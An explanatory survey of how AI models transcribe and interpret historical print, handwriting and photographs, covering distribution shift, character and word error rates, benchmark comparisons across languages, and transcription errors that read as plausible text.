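# How AI Models Perform on Historical and Archival Material

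## What makes historical material different from training data

Archives, libraries and historians use AI models to transcribe old handwriting and print, interpret the language of past centuries, and describe and search old photographs. Most of these models learned from recent text and images, much of it from the web. How well they perform on a parish register or a glass-plate portrait depends on how much, and in what ways, it differs from the material they learned from.

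### Distribution shift

A machine-learning model learns from examples, each of which pairs an input x with its correct label y. For example, an image of a handwritten line is paired with its transcript, or a photograph with its caption. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each input occurring together with each label. The training distribution is the joint distribution that the training examples came from. When the model is used, the inputs and their correct labels come from another distribution, and any difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift.

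*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) adds time to this definition. Each period t has its own distribution P_t, and the training and test data are each a weighted mixture of these distributions. A temporal distribution shift occurs when the two mixtures use different weights and the periods have different distributions. Accuracy tends to fall as the difference between the training and test distributions grows. A web-trained model reading letters from the 1840s is an extreme case, since its training mixture gives that decade almost no weight.

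The joint distribution factors into two parts, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either can change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule that links them to labels stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons. A covariate shift also occurs in the 41 annual volumes of the German patent register, from 1877 to 1918, that Griesshaber and Streb (2025) worked through in *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*. The register switched from Roman to Gothic type in 1894, which made the word "Backofen" (oven) look quite different but left its correct transcript the same.

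In a concept shift, the right label changes for the same input. For example, "computer" means a person who does calculations in an observatory's staff list of 1900, but a machine in an office inventory of 2000. Yao and colleagues describe a faster change in the titles of scientific preprints, where "neural network attack" at first referred to computer security and later more often to machine learning. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any model, because nothing in the training examples signals the change and only new labelled examples can correct it. This is a little too pessimistic for old language, because whether a concept has shifted depends on what counts as the input. If the input includes the date and the rest of the document, the two uses of "computer" are different inputs, and the training text may well contain the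 older sense.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. For example, blacksmiths are common in the census returns of 1850 but rare in modern ones. Real archives combine label shift with other kinds of shift. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) makes the same point about deployed systems in general, and gives fonts as one example of a hidden factor that alters the inputs.

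Some scholarly editions modernise spelling and punctuation, while others keep the original, a practice known as diplomatic transcription. The same image can therefore have two correct transcriptions. In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged 155 historical collections into one dataset. They chose diplomatic transcription and dropped collections whose modernised text they could not restore.

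### Four ways in which old material differs

The physical medium of a historical document can make its content harder for a model to read. Ink fades, parchment stains, and a page near the spine of a bound volume curves away from the camera. Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, list halftone printing (pictures built from dots), physical decay and microfilm copies among the features that web-trained image models have rarely been exposed to. Even one faint stroke can cause an error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read German patent number 609 as 600 because the lower part of the 9 had hardly printed. Beyene and Dancy (2026), in *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics*, argue that artificial damage is a poor substitute for real damage, because models that cope with synthetic speckle often fail on uneven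 microfilm lighting, warped paper and the detail lost when a scan reduces greys to pure black and white. Their own trial tested three systems on one newspaper page from 1837, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

Historical documents also differ in lettering, spelling and layout. Old print uses Gothic letterforms and the long s, which looks like an f. Scribes used thousands of distinct abbreviations, and one document may spell the same word several ways. Margins are often crowded with notes. *The North Star*, an American abolitionist newspaper published from 1847 to 1851, fit seven columns on a page, separated by thin, broken lines. On a page from 1837 that Beyene and Dancy studied, the long-established OCR program Tesseract mistook the dividing lines for text, read straight across the columns, and merged poetry with civic reports.

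Nothing on the page shows that a word's meaning has changed, so even a perfect transcript can mislead. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that language models lean towards modern style and vocabulary when researchers apply them to historical settings.

The world that historical material describes also differs from today's in its clothes, tools, institutions and events. The yearbook portraits in Wild-Time, taken in American high schools from 1930 to 2013, change with fashion and social norms although the labels stay the same. In earlier work that Sebastian and colleagues review, searches of historical photographs for "war bonds" or "battle of the bulge" did badly, while searches for "aircraft" did much better. Luo and colleagues also warn of lookahead bias, where a model whose training text describes how a war ended may appear to predict the ending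 when it has only memorised it.

### Old, damaged and rare

Old documents are often damaged, but age and damage are separate difficulties. *Application of deep learning approaches for medieval historical documents transcription* (2025) deals with Latin charters from the 9th to 11th centuries. Some have stains or missing pieces, but the text is still comfortably legible in the images. The obstacle is the script, because scholars need long experience to master some medieval handwriting.

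The patent registers separate the effect of letterforms from that of age more clearly, because the newer volumes were harder to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro made more errors on the Gothic type used from 1894 than on the older Roman type, and so did the human research assistants, who needed a reading aid for it. Some of the model's increase reflects strict scoring, because Griesshaber and Streb required the long s, which the model struggled to reproduce. They also tested only one page per volume.

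Familiarity with a script can matter more than model size. *When Simpler Is Better* (2026) found that, on medieval Latin manuscripts, small models tuned to the domain had a character error rate 4.3 times lower than DeepSeek-OCR, a far larger system. One of the small models had been trained further on about 195,000 manuscript lines from nine centuries, and the paper attributes the advantage to that exposure. The systems also differ in design, so the ratio does not measure the effect of exposure alone.

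Historical material that is unfamiliar to a model is rarely absent from its training data. Web-scale training sets contain scanned books, digitised newspapers and old photographs. Luo and colleagues gathered 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913, which is enough to train a language model from scratch but far less than modern models are trained on. Even within the historical record, printed books are plentiful and other genres are scarce. Nearly 98% of the tokens came from a single collection of digitised library books, and less than 0.1% came from court proceedings at London's Old Bailey.

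The training data of commercial and open models is harder to establish. Beyene and Dancy tabulate the training sources of 13 systems. The training mix for olmOCR 2, a document-reading model, includes 20,000 historical and handwritten documents. Beyene and Dancy found no historical material reported for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, though its training data may still include some.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that image-text models' zero-shot performance on a concept, meaning their performance without further examples, rises with the logarithm of how often the concept appears in their training data. Going from 100 pictures of a thing to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) plotted the same relation for a model trained on 400 million captioned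 web images. It also showed that sampling rare concepts more often during training raised accuracy on them with almost no loss of accuracy on common ones. Both results concern things that captions name, so applying them to letterforms or abbreviations is an inference, although the medieval Latin result fits it.

### How the systems work

A conventional pipeline for optical character recognition (OCR, for print) or handwritten text recognition (HTR) finds the blocks and lines of text, recognises each line, and puts the lines in reading order. A mistake in finding columns affects every later step. *Handwritten Text Recognition* (Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2025) explains connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the line-reading method that dominated for years. The recogniser cuts the line image into narrow vertical frames and gives each frame a probability for every character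 and for a "blank". It then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so that "SS-mm-y-t-hh" becomes "Smyth". Many pipelines add a language model, which estimates how likely a string of text is without using the image. For a line image x, the system picks the transcript y that makes P(x | y) · P(y) largest, which is the fit to the ink multiplied by the prior likelihood of the words. If the ink fits "Smyth" three times better than "Smith", but "Smith" is fifty times more common in the language model's training text, the product favours "Smith" by about 17 to 1 and the system replaces the old spelling with the modern one.

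A generative vision-language model (VLM) transcribes a page with a single network. It converts the page image and a written instruction into tokens, then writes the transcript one token at a time, each conditioned on the image and the text written so far: P(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x). No separate step identifies the columns or ties a letter to a strip of the page. This lets a VLM use context that a line reader lacks, such as a name that recurs further up the page. However, the expectations about text that the older formula expressed as P(y) are now spread through the network, so an archivist cannot switch them off. When the image is unclear, the model can continue from the text already written alone, sometimes repeating itself endlessly.

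CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for the text. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs found on the internet. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains that training on a batch of N pairs raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two embeddings point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N possible pairings. To search an archive, the system embeds a query such as "aircraft" and ranks the photographs by their similarity to it. A search can fail because the relevant photographs' embeddings are scattered or because the query's embedding is far from them. Across three collections of historical photographs, Sebastian and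 colleagues found almost no correlation between how tightly a term's pictures cluster and how close the term's own embedding is to them. CLIP may therefore group the right photographs together and still not connect them with the cataloguer's word.

### Character and word error rates

To score a transcript, researchers compare it with the ground truth, a version that people have checked. The character error rate (CER) counts the fewest single-character edits that turn one text into the other and divides by the length of the ground truth. In the notation of *HTR-ConvText* (2025):

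CER = (S + I + D) / N

S, I and D are the numbers of substitutions, insertions and deletions, and N is the number of characters in the ground truth. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words.

If a model transcribes the account book line "recd of Mr Smyth 12 yds" and writes "Smith" for "Smyth", it has made one substitution in 23 characters, counting spaces, and 6 words. The character error rate (CER) is 1/23, or 4.3%, and the word error rate (WER) is 1/6, or 16.7%. Reading "12" as "72" would give the same scores, though it would do far more harm to anyone adding up the cloth. Expanding "recd" to "received" adds four characters, giving a CER of 17.4%, but many readers would not call it an error.

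Word error rate (WER) counts a near miss the same as a completely wrong word. In examples from *ExpertHTR* (2026), one model misread "Peupliers" as "Perpilliers", keeping the shape of the word, while another tended to write common words that were not on the page. Each counts as one wrong word, and only character error rate (CER) distinguishes them. Neither measure shows whether an error looks plausible, and a low CER can hide invented text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella et al., 2026) examines this problem.

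CER can exceed 100% because insertions increase the numerator but not the denominator. If a VLM writes the 23-character account-book line three times, it inserts 48 characters, and the CER is 48/23, or 209%. A few such outputs can distort an average. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of VLMs on hard-to-read text, found that a handful of outputs stuck in repetition loops dominated the overall rate of inserted words. Semnani and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer text. They then subtract the result from 1, so higher scores are better. On this measure, the "Smith" transcript scores 95.7% and the looping one 32.4%.

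*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025) collects rules of thumb from earlier work for grading character error rate (CER): below 2.5% is excellent, below 5% very good, from 5% to 10% good, and above 10% poor. These grades are hard to interpret without knowing which text the score covers. In *Reading the Registers of Honorius III without Manual Line Transcription* (2026), a recogniser working on thirteenth-century papal registers had a CER of 7.8% on the lines that an automatic check had matched with the reference text. Its CER was 15.9% over whole pages, where marginal notes, rubrics and mistakes in reading order also counted.

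## How accurately models transcribe old print and handwriting

### The case that handwriting recognition is solved

In late 2025 the historians Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on transcribing old English handwriting. They concluded in Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* that it had solved the problem, meaning that it made errors at a rate comparable to that of the best human typists.

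Humphries and Leddy tested Gemini on 50 handwritten documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, totalling about 10,000 words. The set includes letters, legal documents, minutes and journals from Britain and North America. They tried to choose documents that Google had not used in training, though they could not be certain. Gemini transcribed each document ten times. They prompted it to keep the original spelling, capitals and punctuation, and to put marginal notes and insertions where the writer intended them. Before scoring, they removed differences in spacing, quotation marks and formatting such as underlining. They compared the results with figures for Transkribus, a widely used platform for handwriting recognition, and for human typists.

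| System | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| OpenAI's model | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |
| Transkribus, no fine-tuning | about 8% | about 20% | – | – |
| Transkribus, fine-tuned | about 3% | 6–8% | – | – |
| Experienced typists | 0.95% | – | – | – |
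| Novice typists | 3.2% | – | – | – |

The modified scores leave out errors in capitalization and punctuation, inconsistent formatting, and text that Humphries and Leddy judged ambiguous or illegible. These made up 76% of Gemini's errors. The documents average 200 words, so the strict WER amounts to about nine wrong words per document and the modified WER to fewer than three.

The typists' figures come from a 1980s study in which people copied typewritten text, which is easier than reading old handwriting. The experienced typists' error rates ranged from 0.4% to 1.9%, so Gemini's strict score is towards the weaker end of that range. Its modified score, which leaves out some kinds of error, is better than the typists' average, but Humphries and Leddy don't give a typists' score with the same kinds left out, so the strict score is the fairer comparison. That score is still impressive for a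 general-purpose model that costs about one US cent a page.

Gemini did best when its "thinking", the text a model generates for itself before it answers, was set to the minimum of 128 tokens. Scores at the minimum were up to 75% better than at the low and high settings, which differed little from each other. Humphries and Leddy saw the same pattern in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They suggest that a model's first reading is often right and that longer thinking leads it away from that reading. They base this on a test with a trick picture of a clock. Gemini told the time correctly in 95% of attempts with little thinking, but nearly always failed with a lot. Summaries of its thinking showed that it usually had the right time at first and then confused the two hands. Humphries and Leddy did not trace the same process in a transcription, so their explanation is plausible but untested for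 handwriting.

Humphries and Leddy expect the result to spread beyond English. Eighteen months earlier, Gemini 1.5 got about one word in five wrong, and the next two generations each cut the errors by about 65%. They connect this improvement with "the bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat those built for a single task. If the trend holds, historians working in any language can expect similar accuracy within a few years.

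The trend is steep, but Humphries and Leddy acknowledge that it comes from one small set of English documents. One of their readers found that Gemini reads clear handwriting in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese extremely well, and concluded that the difficulty of the handwriting matters more than the language. The same reader doubted that general models would soon overtake Transkribus on harder handwriting. Another reader had seen Gemini skip whole lines and do poorly on text in the margins.

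### Results across 29 languages

*METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) quotes Humphries and Leddy's conclusion as an example of optimism based on a narrow range of documents. Its benchmark has 453 images in 29 languages, hand-picked from the test portions of 17 existing datasets. About 63% of the images show handwriting. The material includes newspapers, parish registers, ships' logs and medieval prayer books, with some modern documents for comparison. Semnani and colleagues' dataset supplied 290 of the images, ten per language.

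Boillet and colleagues tested 16 systems in early 2026. They gave the general-purpose models one short instruction, to extract the text and add no context, and left most settings at their defaults. They ignored capitalization and line breaks when scoring. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall, with an average character error rate (CER) of 17.6% on print and 28.5% on handwriting. Claude Opus 4.5 was second on handwriting at 31.2%, while GPT-5.1 had a CER of 59.5%.

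These averages cover a very wide spread. The table gives the CER of the two leading models on some of the collections.

| Collection | Material | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINLAM | Printed English and French newspapers, 1925–1930 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| DIY History | English manuscripts | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| PELLET | French personal writings, 1914–1918 | 5.4% | 12.3% |
| HORAE | Medieval Latin books of hours | 7.4% | 11.7% |
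| DAI-CRETDHI | French parish and civil records, 1600–1800 | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Esposalles | Parish marriage records, 17th century | 20.6% | 18.5% |
| ScribbleLens | Dutch ships' journals, 16th–18th century | 49.7% | 27.8% |
| READ-2016 | German administrative records, 1470–1805 | 56.3% | 48.8% |
| Chinese pages from CHURRO | Historical print and handwriting | 83.5% | 92.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro's scores by language ranged from 1.1% for Czech to 73.1% for Chinese. Most collections contribute only ten images, so one bad page can change a score a lot, and small differences between models mean little. Larger tests tend to cover a narrower range of material. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, for example, uses 2,165 expert-transcribed pages, but they all come from six printed volumes of natural history.

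### What the worst scores measure

The CER of 83.5% on the Chinese material probably reflects the page layout more than an inability to read the text, since Gemini 3 Pro had a CER of 5.0% on a collection of modern Chinese handwriting in the same benchmark. Semnani and colleagues found printed Chinese the hardest material in their dataset. Many of the printed Chinese images show two newspaper pages at once, with vertical text, irregularly shaped articles and stray Latin letters. On their similarity measure, where 100% is a perfect transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.6% on printed Chinese and 74.6% on historical Chinese handwriting.

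Errors in reading order alone can ruin a model's score. If a model reads every letter of a two-column page correctly but puts the right-hand column first, an editor correcting the text one character at a time has to delete one column and retype it in the right place. When the columns are equally long, this takes as many edits as the page has characters, apart from a few that match by chance, so the CER is close to 100%.

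*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, which tested models from October 2024, offers a way to estimate how often this happens. Besides the ordinary WER, it reports a "bag of words" rate, the share of ground-truth words missing from the output regardless of position. On 19th-century documents in German, French and Italian, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a WER of 60.0% and a bag-of-words rate of 51.7%. On READ-2016, the German administrative records, the figures were 95.4% and 92.0%. Reading order therefore explains only a small part of the failure on those records, since most of the right words were missing altogether. It may explain far more on newspapers, which the comparison did not include.

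Faults in the ground truth also raise measured error rates. Semnani and colleagues checked 50 examples and found two where the human transcript left out part of the page. If a transcript covers only three-quarters of the text, a model that reads the whole page perfectly still gets a CER of 33%, because every extra character counts as an insertion.

Runaway output also raises error rates, mainly in small open models. LightOnOCR-2, a model with one billion parameters, had a CER of 1,666% on Vietnamese, meaning its surplus text was more than fifteen times as long as the text on the pages. Its average of 255.7% on handwriting is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a typical page. Gemini 3 Pro's CER did not exceed 100% on any collection. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher CER on print (53.5%) than on handwriting (31.2%). It may be leaving out long stretches of dense printed pages rather than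 misreading letters, but Boillet and colleagues do not examine the cause.

Boillet and colleagues also ran Gemini with extended thinking on, the setting that Humphries and Leddy had found harmful. DIY History, a University of Iowa collection, is the part of METATR most like Humphries and Leddy's documents. Gemini's CER on it was 4.3%, about two and a half times their strict figure, even though Boillet and colleagues didn't count capitalization errors. Some of this gap must come from the choice of pages. But even if the settings and the prompt caused the whole gap, and inflated every other score in the same proportion, the average for handwriting would only fall from 28.5% to about 11%, which is still poor by the usual rules of thumb.

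Some material is too hard for any system to transcribe well. Semnani and colleagues calculated the score from always picking the best output among all the systems they tested. On handwriting, the similarity was 59.1% for Hebrew, 32.9% for Khmer and 26.1% for Sanskrit. Faulty transcripts and page layouts may also lower these figures, but the small number of training examples is at least as likely a reason.

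### A model against research assistants

The study of German patent registers is valuable because it scored student assistants and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their transcriptions of the same 41 sample pages. Griesshaber and Streb wanted a dataset of all 306,070 patents in the registers, which fill 9,562 scanned pages. At first they suspected the model of inventing entries that were missing from the students' transcriptions, but when they checked, they found that the students had skipped them. The assistants then corrected their transcriptions until these could serve as ground truth.

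Gemini had the lower character error rate on 27 pages and the students on 13, with one tie. After a second model rejoined entries split between columns, Gemini's output matched 1,378 of the 1,385 entries to within 10% of their characters, while the students' first version matched 1,358. Results for individual facts were more even. Gemini's pipeline got 99.5% of patent numbers right, compared with the students' 97.9%, but only 93.4% of titles, compared with their 96.9%. Griesshaber and Streb attribute much of the gap in titles to their strict scoring of the long s.

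The comparison somewhat favours the model. Griesshaber and Streb repeatedly refined their prompts on the same 41 pages they used for scoring, so the model may be less accurate on the other 9,521 pages. An experienced reader of old German print would probably have made fewer mistakes than the students. Gemini also made five serious errors, including invented words in the title of one patent.

The models are so much cheaper that these doubts may not matter to an economic historian. The students took about two hours per page, so transcribing the whole register by hand would have taken some 19,000 hours and cost about €245,000 at the German minimum wage. The models transcribed it in about a day for roughly $1,200.

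### General models and specialised systems

General models have improved quickly, but specialised systems still beat them on some material. Semnani and colleagues built one such system, CHURRO, by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 VL, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on their dataset of 99,491 historical pages. On their test pages, CHURRO scored a similarity of 82.3% on print and 70.1% on handwriting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general models they tried, scored 80.9% and 63.6%. Qwen 2.5 VL scored 67.8% and 42.9% before fine-tuning, so CHURRO's lead came from training on the historical pages.

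The benefit varied with the language. On Japanese handwriting CHURRO scored 59.6% and Gemini 18.0%, while on English handwriting the gap was only four points. CHURRO scored 6.2% on printed Chinese, for which the training data had just six pages. Semnani and colleagues tried a hybrid in which Microsoft's Azure OCR found the blocks of text and Gemini transcribed them one at a time. On print it scored 52.6%, well below either system alone.

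CHURRO soon lost its overall lead. In METATR, its average CER was 41.0% on print and 58.1% on handwriting, much higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, even though most of the images came from CHURRO's own dataset. Part of this gap comes from a few collections on which CHURRO's CER exceeded 100%. It still did much better than Gemini 3 Pro on Greek (24.2% against 45.8%), Turkish (29.7% against 63.6%) and Romanian (21.1% against 41.3%).

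The comparison of models from October 2024 found no consistent winner either. On modern English handwriting, GPT-4o mini had a CER of 1.7%, against 9.1% for Text Titan I, Transkribus's general-purpose model. Text Titan I did better on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 18th- and 19th-century papers, with 7.1% against 9.5%, although Transkribus may have trained it on those papers. It also did better on the multilingual 19th-century documents, with 14.4% against 41.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the general models there. Claude did better on 18th-century Italian, with 20.6% against 25.9% for Transkribus's Italian model.

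Transkribus and the general models have both improved since then. In *The new Text Titan I ter and how it compares to ChatGPT*, Noble writes for Transkribus that the latest Text Titan, trained on 31 million words, has a CER 30% lower than the original's. Among general models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a CER of 71.2% on READ-2016, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 48.8% on the METATR sample of the same collection. The two tests used different pages and rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that errors fell by about a third. Over a similar period, Gemini's errors on Humphries and Leddy's English documents fell by almost nine-tenths. Accuracy on hard material is improving too, as their argument from scaling predicts, but much more slowly.

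The choice of specialised system also affects these comparisons. *Early Evidence of How LLMs Outperform Traditional Systems on OCR/HTR Tasks* (Kim, Baudru and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with four ready-made recognition tools on 20 handwritten Belgian tables from 1921. Without further training, the tools produced nothing useful from the handwriting. One, TrOCR, often repeated phrases from its training examples even after fine-tuning on half the lines. None of the four was built for historical handwriting, so the comparison favoured the general models.

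Medieval manuscripts are a harder test. The *ICDAR 2026 Competition on Multilingual Medieval Handwriting Recognition* (2026) set three tasks of increasing difficulty. The first used languages in the training data, the second used Occitan, a related language that was not in it, and the third used an undisclosed non-Romance language, which turned out to be Czech. In *A Free Lunch?*, Kiessling (2026) ran two specialised systems on the test set. Medusa was a competition entry built on a VLM with 9 billion parameters, and PP-OCRv6 was a compact line recogniser with 16 million parameters that Kiessling had adapted and trained on historical material.

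| Language | PP-OCRv6: CER (WER) | Medusa: CER (WER) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 3.4% (15.8%) | 3.7% (15.9%) |
| Latin | 8.7% (39.7%) | 13.1% (44.0%) |
| Spanish | 8.0% (31.0%) | 11.2% (32.7%) |
| Occitan | 6.6% (36.0%) | 5.7% (21.9%) |
| Czech | 18.1% (70.3%) | 15.7% (64.9%) |

Both systems received images of single lines, so page layout cannot explain these errors. The better system still got four in ten Latin words wrong. Medusa did better on Occitan and Czech, and its developers had trained it on a lot of both. They had reported a CER of 10.8% for Czech, but Kiessling could not reproduce it with their released software. The results show that a model over 500 times smaller can match or beat a large VLM when both have trained on medieval hands. They do not show how general models compare with specialists, because Kiessling did not test Gemini or Claude on these lines.

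Kiessling first had to change several settings that suit modern text. PP-OCRv6 normally shrinks each line to a height of 48 pixels, which blurs fine strokes and abbreviation marks. Doubling the height cut its CER on the first task from 18.4% to 10.1%. The standard training procedure also discards lines that an existing recogniser does badly on, on the assumption that their transcripts are faulty. That filter removed about 3% of the original training data but 17% of a sample of historical lines, many of them correctly transcribed.

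Specialising can also make a model less accurate on material outside its new training data. After Kiessling fine-tuned PP-OCRv6 on manuscripts in medieval languages other than Czech, its CER on Czech rose from 12.4% to 18.1%, apparently because the model had lost some of what it had learned from more varied material.

Specialised systems already transcribe medieval manuscripts on a large scale. In *CoMMA, a Large-scale Corpus of Multilingual Medieval Archives*, Clérice, Gabay and colleagues transcribed more than 23,000 manuscripts in Latin and Old French, with an average CER of 9.7%. Older and more damaged writing is harder to transcribe. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) cites a recogniser for Greek papyri whose CER was 12% on clearly written lines and 26% on lines with gaps.

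### Models from the second half of 2026

METATR's published results only cover models up to early 2026, and the tests of later models are smaller. RISE, a research support group at the University of Basel, tests new models on a collection of short historical tasks. Its *Medieval Manuscripts* test requires an exact transcription of 12 images from a 15th-century manuscript in late medieval German, in which Hans and Peter Rot described their pilgrimages.

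RISE's *Release v0.8.3* records tests from November 2026 in which models' thinking again interfered with their transcripts. One of Google's Gemini 4 models, Neon, returned an empty or incomplete answer for every page of the manuscript because its thinking had used up the space allowed for output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost eight answers on the same task in a similar way. These failures show that a strong model can deliver no usable transcript if the settings are wrong, but they don't measure how well either model reads medieval German.

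RISE's *Benchmark Results* also cover a related task, extracting authors, dates and other details from printed bibliographies. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 82.8 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra 82.7, barely higher than the older Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.5. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same week scored 78.7 and 31.6, a far bigger difference than any between the leading models. *WildHandBench* (2026) tested 18 models on handwritten text, tables and formulas that were not specifically historical, and the best model scored 71.85%.

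### Where "solved" is true

Humphries and Leddy's claim holds for legible English handwriting of the 18th and 19th centuries in letters, minutes, journals and similar documents. It also requires a model at least as good as Gemini 3 Pro, set to minimal thinking, and a prompt that asks for the original spelling. Even then, three to nine words in every 200 are wrong, depending on whether errors in capitals and punctuation count. Clean print in a simple layout is at least as easy in several European languages, as the scores for Czech and for the newspapers of the 1920s show. French wartime letters and Latin books of hours are almost as easy.

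The claim is false for early modern German records, Dutch ships' journals, Chinese newspapers and most medieval handwriting. A document's language is a poor predictor of whether the claim holds for it. Gemini 3 Pro's CER on English was 4.3% in DIY History but 23.3% on the English pages from CHURRO, one of which has 3,830 words. An archive can find out whether the claim holds for its own collection only by transcribing a sample of pages by hand and scoring the model against them.

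## Transcription errors that read as correct text

Older OCR programs often turn a faint word into a string such as "Srnyth", which any reader can see is wrong. Vision-language models (VLMs) more often write a different word that fits the sentence. An archive that scores a sample of pages learns how many characters the model gets wrong, but not whether someone who sees only the transcript could notice the errors.

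### Fidelity and five kinds of error

Fidelity is how closely a transcript matches what is on the page, including its misspellings and gaps. A transcript with low fidelity can still be plausible, meaning that it reads like something a person of the time might have written. A transcript with a low character error rate (CER) can also lack fidelity where it matters most, because CER counts every wrong character equally, however much it changes the meaning.

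The table shows what different errors do to an invented line of 24 characters from an account book, "paid Mr Smyth for musick".

| Error | Transcript | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Misread letter | paid Mr Smvth for musick | 4.2% |
| Normalisation | paid Mr Smyth for music | 4.2% |
| Over-historicising | paid Mr Smyth for muſick | 4.2% |
| Substitution | paid Mrs Smyth for musick | 4.2% |
| Invented text | paid Mr Smyth 5s for musick | 12.5% |
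| Omission | paid Mr Smyth | 45.8% |

Normalisation silently changes old or irregular spelling, capitals or punctuation to the modern standard. Over-historicising inserts old letters or forms that the source does not contain, here a long s. Substitution replaces one name or word with another. Invented text corresponds to nothing legible on the page, and an omission leaves out text that is there. Only the misread letter in the first row looks wrong to a reader who cannot see the original.

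The first four transcripts have the same CER, although "music" would trouble few historians and "Mrs" turns one person into another. Gardella et al. object to CER and word error rate (WER) mainly because both count all errors equally, whatever they do to the meaning. *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), by an editor of the letters of US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, gives a real example. Gemini 3 Pro read "Vetos" as "Votes" in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills. On a page of 2,000 characters, those two substitutions add 0.1 percentage points to the CER, as much as two wrong commas. A low CER still means that few characters on the page are wrong, but these two changed what the letter said about the presidency.

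### Hard cases

Expanding "recd" to "received" counts as a normalisation error in a diplomatic transcript but is correct in an edition that expands all abbreviations. Writing "rec[eive]d" works for readers of either, because the brackets show which letters the editor added. Unmarked expansions are risky because the reader cannot see that the model has made a choice. "Sr", for example, can stand for "Sir" or "Senior".

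Damaged words raise a similar problem. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), a follow-up to the English handwriting tests, mentions a word that a transcriber could give as "pow[er]", "pow" or "[illegible]". The first version keeps the surviving letters and marks the guess. The second keeps the letters but hides the damage, and the third discards three legible letters. A plain "power" is the easiest to read but the least faithful, since its last two letters are invented even if the guess is right. CER cannot show which version is best because the score depends on which one the ground truth uses. For example, "power" contains two errors if the ground truth has "pow" but none if it has "power".

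It is safer to class a change from "Smyth" to "Smith" as a substitution than as normalisation, because the spelling may be all that distinguishes two families in a parish. Corrections by the original writer are even harder to classify. The Taylor and Fillmore edition prints both the word that a writer covered up and the word written over it. Under that policy, a transcript with only the final word has an omission, but the same transcript would be acceptable in an edition meant to provide a clean reading text. Gemini could not read one such covered word, and the overwriting also made it misread the final one.

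### Why the common word wins

Generative models face the same trade-off as older recognisers, between how well a word fits the ink and how common it is. Bayes' rule shows how the outcome depends on the state of the page. If a name must be either "Smyth" or "Smith", the odds that it is "Smyth" are:

P(Smyth | image) / P(Smith | image) = [P(image | Smyth) / P(image | Smith)] · [P(Smyth) / P(Smith)]

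The table applies this to four pages, with invented numbers. With faint ink alone, the odds of "Smyth" are 3 to 50, as in the earlier example, or a probability of about 6%.

| Page | Fit of the image, Smyth to Smith | Prior odds, Smyth to Smith | Probability of Smyth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ink | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 50 | 95% |
| Faint ink | 3 to 1 | 1 to 50 | 6% |
| Letter lost | 1 to 1 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
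| Faint ink, with a clear "Smyth" higher up | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 86% |

A model that always writes the most likely name will write "Smith" in the second and third cases, and its transcript will look as certain as in the first. If an archive has 1,020 badly faded names, of which 1,000 are "Smith" and 20 are "Smyth", the model will be right 98% of the time but will get every "Smyth" wrong. Favoring likely words reduces the total number of errors but concentrates the remaining ones on unusual words, which are often the ones a historian is looking for.

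A VLM does not calculate these terms separately, but experiments on altered text suggest the trade-off is real. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) took modern web text, changed about 5% of the characters, and printed the result as clean, legible pages. In some versions they shuffled the letters inside a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". A faithful system should copy the shuffled word.

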